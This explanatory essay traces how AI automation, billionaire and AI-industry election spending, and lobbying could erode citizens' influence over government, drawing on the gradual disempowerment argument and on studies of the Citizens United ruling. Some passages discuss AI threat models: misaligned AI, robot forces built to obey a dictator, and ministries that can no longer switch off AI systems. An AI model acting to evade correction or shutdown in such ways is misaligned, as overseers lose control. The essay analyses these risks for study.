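# How political money, falling participation and AI in government could weaken citizens' control of the state

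## Why governments answer to citizens, and how AI could change that

Democratic control is the ability of citizens to choose, correct and remove those who govern them, and through them to shape policy. The law protects it with the rights to vote, to speak, to form parties and unions, and to take the state to court. Most fears for democracy concern the loss of those rights, whether through a coup or a government that cancels an election. Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead governments to take less and less notice of what citizens want, even if citizens keep all their rights and go on voting. A lasting loss of citizens' ability to influence collective decisions, even where elections continue, is called disempowerment.

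That is possible because formal power, which the law grants, is different from actual power, which comes from money, organisation or force. In a village football club, every member has one vote at the annual meeting. But if one member owns the field, the club plays when that member likes, without any change to the club's rules. The vote still matters, because the other members can elect a committee to look for another field, but how much it matters depends on whether there is one.

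### Two channels of control

To the extent that governments serve their people's interests, they do so partly because people make them, by voting, protesting, and joining unions and parties. People also influence governments without intending to, because a state depends on their work, the taxes it brings in, soldiers and police who carry out orders, and millions of people who obey rules without being watched. A government that lets its population fall sick and go unschooled reduces its revenue and weakens its army. So even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has some reason to look after it.

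Leverage is the harm that citizens can do to a government or business by withholding work, taxes or cooperation. Bus drivers have a lot of leverage when commuters depend on them, but they would have none if the buses drove themselves. Leverage is different from responsiveness, which is how much a policy's chance of being adopted rises with a group's support for it. Suppose a town council builds 70% of the playgrounds that most local parents want and 50% of those that most parents don't want. Parents' support raises the chance by 20 percentage points, which is the council's responsiveness to them. If the council built 70% in both cases, parents would still get most of the playgrounds they wanted, but they would have no influence over which ones were built.

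The two channels are connected, and *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models the connection as a small game between a government and a citizen, reworking an older framework by the economist Albert Hirschman. The government has just taken something worth 1 from the citizen, say by raising a tax or cutting a service. The citizen has three options. Exit means withdrawing support in any form, from emigrating to working less to voting for the opposition, for a payoff of E. Loyalty means accepting the loss and carrying on as before, for a payoff of 0. Voice means protesting or lobbying, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. The government then either returns the benefit or ignores the complaint, in which case the citizen must choose between exit and loyalty. A loyal citizen is worth L to the government, in taxes, investment or political support.

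The way to solve such a game is to start at the end. A citizen whom the government has ignored will exit only if E is greater than 0. If E is 0 or less, the government knows that the citizen will stay whatever it does, so it keeps both the benefit and the citizen (1 + L) and has no reason to give way. If E is above 0, ignoring the complaint leaves the government with 1 and giving way leaves it with L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. Both conditions have to hold. The citizen needs somewhere to go, and the government must value the citizen's loyalty more than what it took. (The citizen, for their part, will bother with voice only if 1 − c is at least as large as E.)

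An example with invented numbers illustrates how automation could matter. Suppose L is 3, E is 0.2 and c is 0.3. The citizen protests, wins, and ends up with 0.7. Now suppose machines take over most of what the citizen used to do for the treasury, so that L drops to 0.5 while E and c stay the same. The citizen has the same right to protest, and protesting is no harder, but the government would now ignore it. The citizen can foresee this, so takes the 0.2 instead of protesting. Clark, Golder and Golder wrote about democratisation, so applying their model to automation is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

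Automation could also lower E. Skilled workers have a better exit than unskilled ones because they can change careers more easily, but that advantage shrinks if machines also do the jobs they would move to. L differs from group to group. If a government stops needing its clerks but still needs its investors, influence may shift from the clerks to the investors rather than simply disappear.

There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, in this model voting against the incumbent is a form of exit and political support is part of L, so where elections are honest and close, a government still depends on people even if it could do without their work. Second, people who cannot leave have a reason to organise together that people who can leave easily do not, so their influence need not shrink in proportion to their exit options.

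The model also explains why the erosion would be hard to see. Governments ignore people who have no credible exit, whether or not they depend on them, so an observer can learn very little from a quiet population about whether the government needs it. Most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until May 1989, when the Hungarian border with Austria opened and East Germans had a way out. Conversely, a government could stop depending on its citizens years before anyone tested whether it still did.

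### The gradual disempowerment argument

The claim that AI could do this to states, and do it slowly, received its main statement in January 2025, in a paper that became known by the phrase "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, published it that July at a machine-learning conference. As it concerns states, the argument goes roughly like this:

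1. Large social systems, the state among them, have stayed more or less in line with human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and the systems cannot function unless people take part.
2. AI increasingly replaces human labour and human thinking inside those systems.
3. A state that does not need its citizens' labour has little incentive to secure their representation.
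4. AI also gives the state new means of influencing what people believe and do, which makes it harder for them to organise in their own defence.
5. So both channels weaken, and losses in the economy, in culture and in politics may feed one another.
6. Past some point citizens no longer have the influence they would need to reverse the process.

Citizens could lose influence over the state without any AI system seeking power, unlike in the more familiar scenario where a machine with its own aims seizes control. A firm replaces its accountants with software because it is cheaper, a ministry replaces its caseworkers for the same reason, and a party finds that advertising works better than volunteers. Each decision can be sensible, lawful and well-intentioned, but together they have the side effect of reducing citizens' influence.

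Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may well get better. They may have good clinics and receive their benefits on time, while the government has little need to ask what they think. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect even their basic needs and freedoms. Relative disempowerment is easier to believe and harder to object to. It is dangerous mostly because people who are treated well but have no influence can't insist on good treatment if the government later stops providing it.

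The paper is a position paper that offers a conceptual argument and no new data. Premise 2 is a forecast. Premise 3, on which nearly all of the argument depends, is a claim about how governments behave, and one would want to check it against actual governments. Even if premise 3 is true, it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. People in a democracy keep their votes when they lose their jobs, so the paper still has to explain why millions of people without work would fail to use them.

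*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises a different objection. It accepts that states may lose their reason to look after citizens, but disputes that all humans would lose power. Somebody will still own the machines, and if AI systems earn no wages, all income will come from ownership and go to people, though perhaps to very few of them. It is also hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control, unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. The notes include a guess that a world in which alignment succeeds but every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

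This is a strong reply to the claim about humanity, but it offers ordinary voters very little comfort. Someone who owns no part of a data centre has lost influence over the state whether that influence has passed to a machine or to a few hundred shareholders, so even the weaker conclusion, that a small group of people holds control, is bad for democracy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to AI may be an improvement, given how selfish and incompetent human officials can be. AI may make better decisions, but that leaves open who could correct the system if it went wrong. The paper also argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But responding in time requires citizens, or officials who still answer to them, to have enough influence to force a change, and they would be losing that influence as the process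 went on.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Measurements of what AI systems can do help show how far premise 2 already holds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the system completes with a given reliability, such as half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices that the company's newest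 models designed from scratch, two open problems about black holes that they solved, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they put into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. More than 1,000 AI agents also worked together for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that the tasks models complete with 80% success are about nine minutes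 long inside Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. Even so, METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

The gap between a week and nine minutes is smaller than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. METR's human testers are new to a task, as a new hire would be, whereas a company's own researchers know their code and do the same job much faster. Naam accepts that this could explain a gap of up to ten times, but finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between horizons projected from benchmark scores and those inside OpenAI and Google. METR warns that even a long horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing results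 that no program can score. So states still need their people's work in 2026, and the argument about disempowerment concerns what happens if the trend continues.

### From wages to delegated decisions

Capital means income-producing assets, such as companies, data centres, chips, AI models or a bakery's oven. Here it also means the owners of those assets when they act in politics. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If a bakery has £100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and £65 goes to the staff and £35 to the owner, its labour share is 65%. An oven that loads and empties itself would change that split by doing some of the staff's work.

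AI could begin to weaken citizens' control of the state by shifting national income from wages to capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, shrinks a great deal and nobody redistributes the proceeds, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and others will find it increasingly hard to regain influence by working hard. Statisticians can measure the labour share, but any estimate of how far AI will reduce it is a forecast.

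Owners of capital then gain influence through election spending and lobbying, and because governments want to keep investment in the country. This link does not depend on AI, so researchers can study it in today's politics.

Meanwhile, fewer citizens take part in politics. People who lose their jobs may also lose the union, the coworkers and the spare money that drew them into it, though anger could make them more active instead. The evidence comes mainly from industrial robots and older kinds of automation, which replaced different workers from those AI may replace.

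Next, the state comes to need its people less, as taxes on work bring in a smaller share of its revenue. The closest existing comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. Rulers have also always needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of a dictator with an army and police force of drones and robots built to obey every order. No government has such a force, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

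Finally, officials hand decisions to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this can weaken control while leaving authority in place. A ministry keeps the legal right and physical access it needs to switch a system off, but no longer has staff who know how to do the work without it. Nobody switches it off, because that would stop payments or hospital services. To avoid this, the ministry has to maintain a separate fallback system, keep people who can still do the job, and rehearse the changeover before it needs one.

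## What political spending buys in elections

American law lets the owners of capital spend as much as they like on elections, provided they do not coordinate with candidates' campaigns. Much of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on the same condition. A super PAC cannot give money to a candidate, but it can buy advertisements that praise the candidate or attack a rival. In 2024 billionaires and their families put more than $2.6 billion into federal elections, nearly a fifth of all the money spent, according to Fordham's *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy* (2025). If AI moves income from wages to capital, such donors will have more to give, but how much that matters depends on what the money buys.

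Money can determine who can afford to run for office. During a campaign, it can persuade voters, or at least make a candidate's name familiar to them. Spending against one politician can also frighten others. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose after $8 million of attack advertisements may avoid the issue the donors care about, and the donors then get what they want without spending more.

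### Why winners have bigger budgets

Candidates who win usually have more money behind them than candidates who lose. This is weak evidence that the money won the election, because donors want good relations with officeholders and so give to candidates who are already likely to win. After the November 2026 elections, the Republican lobbyist Sam Geduldig said in The Straits Times' *US midterms* that "money flows to where the power is perceived to be".

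In the 2026 race for governor of Florida, two networks of super PACs with money from the AI industry backed the same winning candidate, the Republican Byron Donalds, although they wanted opposite policies. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state AI laws, which is known as preemption, while Public First wants stricter regulation. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First's advertisements cited Donalds's apparent opposition to preemption. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him, but according to NDTV Profit he ended up favouring state regulations that its funders oppose. Both networks can count his victory as a success, even though they can't both have bought his support for their policies.

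The bias can also make money look useless or even harmful, because donors sometimes give more to candidates who are in trouble and who then lose anyway. Measuring the effect of money requires a natural experiment, which here means a change in spending that affected some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the candidates' prospects.

### What happened when the rules changed

In January 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, that governments may not restrict independent political spending by companies and unions. Nearly half the states had such restrictions and had to drop them, while the others had none to drop. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, used this split to estimate what the ruling did to elections for state legislatures. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one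 change from another:

effect = (change in Republicans' chance of winning where the ruling lifted a ban) − (change in Republicans' chance of winning elsewhere)

As an invented example, if the chance rose from 50% to 60% in states that lost their bans and from 50% to 56% in the rest, 6 points would be attributed to the national mood and the remaining 4 to the ruling. An early version of the study, Klumpp, Mialon and Williams's *Money Talks* (2012), applied this method to 31,080 races between 2000 and 2010. It adjusted for each state's usual leaning, sitting legislators and direct donations to candidates, and estimated an effect of two to three percentage points. The final version found about 4 points in races for state houses of representatives, and 10 or more in several states. CBS News reports 15 points for North Carolina and Tennessee.

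Four points is an average over all races, including those in which no outside group spent anything, so the effect where the money went was presumably larger. Spending did rise. In 18 states with usable data, *Money Talks* cites a 100% increase in states that had lost bans, relative to those that never had them. In North Carolina, three groups connected with one retail executive, Art Pope, accounted for 72% of outside spending in 2010. Republicans won 20 of the 27 races that Pope's groups targeted, and took both chambers of the legislature for the first time since 1870. (The groups presumably picked races they thought they could win, so the 20 wins are open to the same doubt as any other winning record.)

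Changes in who ran may explain part of the effect. In the final version, Democrats became less likely to contest races after the ruling, and Republican incumbents became more likely to run again. The 2012 version found no significant change in the number of candidates from either party, so this result is less certain than the one about who won.

Other studies of the same ruling also found Republican gains. *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) found gains in state legislatures, amounting to five percentage points of the seats according to the researchers' summary on Election Law Blog. *The Impact of Citizens United* (Balles, 2024) found that Republican candidates for governor gained 7 to 11 points of the vote, and that some voters stayed at home. According to research summarised by the Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, the new legislatures in states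 that had dropped their restrictions cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 percent and passed pro-business laws on lawsuits, but did not change their gun laws. If these states had simply been moving to the right for other reasons, their gun laws should have changed too.

These studies all rest on one ruling and nearly the same list of states, so they confirm one another less than their number suggests. Republicans did very well nationwide in 2010. If they would have done even better in the states with bans for some unrelated reason, such as a deeper recession in Michigan and Ohio, the method would wrongly credit the difference to the ruling. Business also did not always use its new freedom to spend. *Independent Spending in State Supreme Court Elections After Citizens United* finds that pro-union groups became much more active in those elections after 2010, while pro-business groups apparently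 became less active. Most people know very little about their state legislator, so advertising may well change more votes in state legislative races than in a race for the US Senate. Still, the best available estimate is an effect of a few points on who wins state legislative seats, which is large enough to change control of a closely divided chamber.

Brazil capped what candidates for mayor could spend. The cap jumped at a cut-off, so otherwise very similar towns had different limits. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) compared these towns and found that more candidates ran under stricter caps. Candidates were also less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and sitting mayors won re-election less often. So money had been keeping some people out of the race and protecting those already in office.

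This makes caps a promising remedy for unequal access to office, although more open elections do not necessarily produce better government. The United States could not easily adopt such caps. *Citizens United* protects independent spending, so even if the courts allowed a cap on candidates' own spending, super PACs could still spend without limit. That could leave candidates more dependent on wealthy outsiders.

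### The biggest spenders of 2026

The midterms of 3 November 2026, the congressional elections held midway through a president's term, were the most expensive elections in American history. The figures below for Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency industry come from The Straits Times, which used Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, and those for the two AI networks come from NDTV Profit.

| Spender | Total | Largest effort | Result |
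|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | over $445 million | $205 million in Texas, backing Ken Paxton (Republican) for the Senate | Paxton lost |
| Crypto industry | $166 million | $64 million against Sherrod Brown (Democrat) in the Ohio Senate race | Brown won |
| Public First | over $63 million | $15 million for Alex Bores in a New York Democratic primary | Bores lost |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | $8 million against Alex Bores in the same primary | Bores lost |

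In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put Musk's spending in Texas higher, at roughly $224 million for Republicans, who lost nearly all the statewide races.

These defeats don't show that money no longer works. The president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Paxton might have lost by more without Musk's money. His opponent, James Talarico, also raised and spent more than Paxton's own campaign did, so both sides were well funded. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, backed a winner in Nebraska, where it spent over $11.9 million on Senator Pete Ricketts. But Ricketts was an incumbent who won easily and may not have needed the money.

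California may be a better example of the power of money. Its voters voted on a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and billionaires outspent the measure's supporters by 250 to 1. On election night, the measure looked likely to fail. Ballot measures carry no party label, so voters have less to go on besides advertising. But they may also have simply disliked the tax.

### Judging the two AI networks by one standard

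Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First began a few months later to oppose it. By September 2026 the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donation must not fund elections. That condition probably matters less than it seems, because a nonprofit that can pay for its educational work with a restricted gift has more of its other money left for elections. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows that Public First Action gave over $15 million to the super PAC that backed Bores. Each network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

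The totals in the table are hard to compare. Public First's figure is its own and covers more than the filings do. Transformer's trackers for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, its two spending arms, show that they had reported $18.5 million and $7.9 million of independent spending in federal races by 1 December, or about $26 million together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, also built on FEC data, puts that network's spending at $37.3 million across 50 races. Leading the Future therefore spent more in federal races, although the headline totals suggest the reverse. State races such as Florida's explain some of the gap between filings and totals, and general campaigning on AI may explain more. The filings also have limits. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* accused two of Leading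 the Future's committees of using shell companies to hide whom they paid.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published the count, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, but its co-founder, Brad Carson, called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Neither these counts nor Carson's claim shows how many of each network's candidates would have lost without its money.

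A group's win count is weak evidence of whether its spending worked. If Leading the Future had picked 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning, it would have expected about 41 winners even if its money did nothing (0.85 × 48 = 40.8). If the money raised every candidate's chance by 4 percentage points, the average effect that Klumpp and colleagues found for a change in the law, Leading the Future would gain about two extra winners and Public First fewer than one. Luck alone could easily move Leading the Future's total by two or three. A well-aimed campaign might have a larger effect in some races, but it would not be possible to tell that from the win count either.

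Contested races are more informative, but both networks mostly avoided them in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to these races. Late in the campaign, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, at $5.2 million according to Citation Needed. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, lost after the network had spent over $500,000 on each. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, while its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

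This is roughly what one would expect if party decided the contested races and the networks' money decided very few. In Florida's 25th district, candidates backed by the two networks ran against each other. Public First had spent $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future about $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

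Money is more likely to have mattered in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. Leading the Future put over $27 million into primaries for this reason, believing it could build name recognition there and shape candidates' approach to AI. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly won her primary with $1.6 million of help from Public First, and that money could well have made the difference. But Jesse Jackson Jr. lost a primary in Illinois despite $1.4 million from Leading the Future.

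### The Bores primary

Alex Bores was a member of New York's state assembly and the architect of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides who takes the seat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million attacking him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him. Most of that came in the last two weeks before the vote. Jobs and Democracy PAC's (2026) *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* shows a running total of only $3.9 million on 9 June. Smaller groups brought the total spent for Bores to $19 million, according to Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

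Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, and he lost, though perhaps not because of the spending. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him. The network did not get a friendlier member of Congress either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a halt to building data centres, and promised on election night not to take cues from either AI company. If the aim was to change how the district's representative votes on AI, the money achieved very little. But it may have kept out of Congress someone who would have made AI regulation a personal cause and knew how to draft a law on it.

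Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost, but its advertising may still have worked. If the attacks lost Bores six points and the support won back five, both sides' spending had an effect, but the result would show only the net loss of one point.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin is not neutral, and little-known candidates often rise during a campaign. But most of Public First's money arrived in the last two weeks, so it cannot explain any large earlier rise, and publicity from the attacks remains a plausible cause.

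Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the race. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would give no more. When funding is very concentrated, a group can lose a large part of its budget because a few people change their minds.

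### Whether the spending frightened anyone

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect to become targets if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores made much the same argument during the campaign. Public First hopes to send the opposite signal. Carson told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear a "Death Star" at their door for raising the subject.

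Deterrence of this kind would leave almost no trace in election results, because it works on people whom the network never attacked, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. Good evidence would come from comparing similar politicians who differ in their exposure to the threat, such as those facing a close primary and those about to retire. If the more exposed politicians dropped AI bills after June 2026 and the others did not, fear of the money would be a reasonable explanation. Testimony from their staff and interviews with people who considered running but decided against it would strengthen that explanation. A change of tone alone is much weaker evidence, because politicians also follow their voters.

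The evidence so far that political spending deters politicians from opposing a donor's interests consists of individual cases, and the one that fits best comes from crypto. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024, according to NOTUS's *Sherrod Brown Eclipsed Jon Husted’s Fundraising*, and Brown, a critic of the industry, lost. Ackley's *Crypto Super PAC Draws Notice, Fear With Huge Campaign War Chest* notes that when Brown ran again in 2026, he promised to keep an open mind and acknowledged crypto as part of the American economy. The threat may therefore have worked, but the industry still spent $64 million against Brown, and he won. A threat gives politicians a reason to comply only if complying protects them, and others could reasonably conclude from Ohio that softening their position gains them nothing.

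The AI cases are mostly evidence against deterrence. According to Axios, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, kept campaigning for AI safety after the White House had pressed for the withdrawal of an AI transparency bill, and he also attacked AI super PACs by name and won election to the state senate. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million of support from Leading the Future, still called for federal guardrails after winning. These cases show that the threat does not silence everyone, but they include only politicians who chose to speak, so they cannot show how many it silenced.

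Politicians also weigh the threat of donors' spending against the risk of angering voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be more afraid of opposing voters, who had turned against AI, than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, the threat of spending should deter politicians most on issues that voters are not following, such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm. This is a guess, but it is consistent with spending having stronger effects in state races that get little attention.

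### Votes that lawmakers have yet to cast

The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so nobody knows yet how the winners will vote on AI. Leading the Future may need fewer of them to block regulation than Public First needs to pass it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop one, while passing one also takes a majority of the House and usually the president's approval. But Leading the Future would also need 60 Senate votes to pass preemption.

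A vote on preemption would be a fairer test than the election results. Researchers could compare the votes of lawmakers the networks supported with those of colleagues from the same party who had held similar views but received nothing. Even then, some of the difference in votes would arise because each network chose people who already seemed to agree with it.

Voters may have had little say on this question in either case. Most of the networks' advertising was about health care, the cost of living and corruption, and did not mention AI, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. Someone who chose a candidate because of an advertisement about hospital bills may not have known that the group paying for it cared about AI laws.

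## How companies influence policy between elections

Most government decisions that matter to a company happen between elections, in committees and agencies that few voters follow. Companies influence these decisions mainly by meeting officials, by supplying expertise and sometimes the text of laws, and by controlling investment that governments want. If AI makes the owners of capital richer, they can afford more lobbyists and lawyers, and governments will have more reason to keep them investing.

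### Who gets a meeting

Even if donors meet politicians more often than other people do, their donations may not be the reason. People tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet their allies. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by using an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to ask for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen CREDO members in each district were ready to attend, and all of them had given money to political campaigns. The email to 64 randomly chosen offices described the attendees as local campaign donors. The email to the other 127 was identical except that it called them "local constituents".

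| Who came to the meeting | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The label had a large effect on who turned up but little on whether the group got a meeting. But the 12.5% is only eight offices out of 64, and the 2.4% is three out of 127. The email never claimed that the donors had given to the legislator, so a large donor who knows the legislator personally probably gets more access. An office may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious about the issue. The experiment can't show whether the meetings changed policy, since only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions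 from the two groups.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no such advantage when they sent freedom-of-information requests to American cities and towns. The two results are compatible because officials can favour donors only where they have some choice. A chief of staff can choose whom to meet, but the law obliges a city to answer a records request.

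Many lobbyists used to work for the politicians they now lobby, and their clients may be paying for their expertise or their connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed lower for a long time. The lobbyist's expertise didn't change when the senator left, so clients appear to have been paying for the connection. The fall in revenue was also larger when the senator was more senior.

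Senators may leave because their party is in decline, which could hurt the lobbyist's business even if the lost connection didn't matter. But an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports the same sharp drop for a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. Lobbyists kept most of their revenue, so clients were presumably also paying for expertise and other contacts. Fees measure only what clients think a connection is worth, which may be more than they gain from it.

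The head of a very large company may not need a lobbyist to reach senior officials. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president. Very few opponents of the sales could have put their case to the president in the same way, though the timing doesn't prove that the relationship decided the matter.

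### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government policy is worth. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder were still puzzled by this in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of defence goods and services, or roughly $10,000 for every dollar given. By one estimate, $192,000 of donations in 1985 saved a sugar subsidy worth over $1 billion a year. Companies would give more if donations regularly earned such returns, but 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no committee for making political donations, and only 4% of such committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

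Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that donations buy very few votes in Congress. They reviewed nearly 40 studies, and in about three out of four tests donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They also analyzed the ratings that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave to House members between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from business was associated with a rise of at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of donations disappeared. They think most donors give much as they might to a charity, because they care about the election or a friend asked them to, rather than as an investment. About 21 million Americans gave in 2000, an average of $115 each.

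Economists have suggested other answers. Legislators may sell influence cheaply because they compete with one another for donors, but if influence is cheap, it is hard to see why so many companies don't buy it. Or legislators may have more bargaining power than companies, and collect donations by threatening them with regulation while changing very little.

I find neither of these as plausible as a simpler possibility, that money matters mostly in places where studies of votes do not look.

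A committee has usually settled a bill's details by the time the House votes on it, so a company that got a sentence changed in committee doesn't need to change anyone's vote. Studies of votes would miss that influence, along with any deterrent effect of a donor's money. Ansolabehere and colleagues also wrote before super PACs existed.

Lobbying budgets pose the same puzzle today. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Older technology companies spend more. In the same three months, Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Apple spent $3.1 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic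 and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

These are small sums for such companies. Nvidia's market value in October was about $6 trillion, so a rule that changed it by 0.1% would be worth $6 billion, about 700 times what the company would spend on lobbying in a year at that pace. Companies may spend so little partly because officials have limited time, so a budget ten times larger wouldn't get them ten times as many meetings. If so, we can't infer much about a company's influence from a small lobbying budget.

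Spending is rising steeply, however. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a nonprofit that monitors the government, puts the three AI companies' combined spending 61% above the same quarter of 2025. POGO's total is $7.5 million, while the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but these better explain why the companies are hard to compare with one another. The campaigner Brendan Steinhauser exaggerates when he claims in POGO's article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic has funded a network that campaigns for stricter rules.

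### Who writes the text

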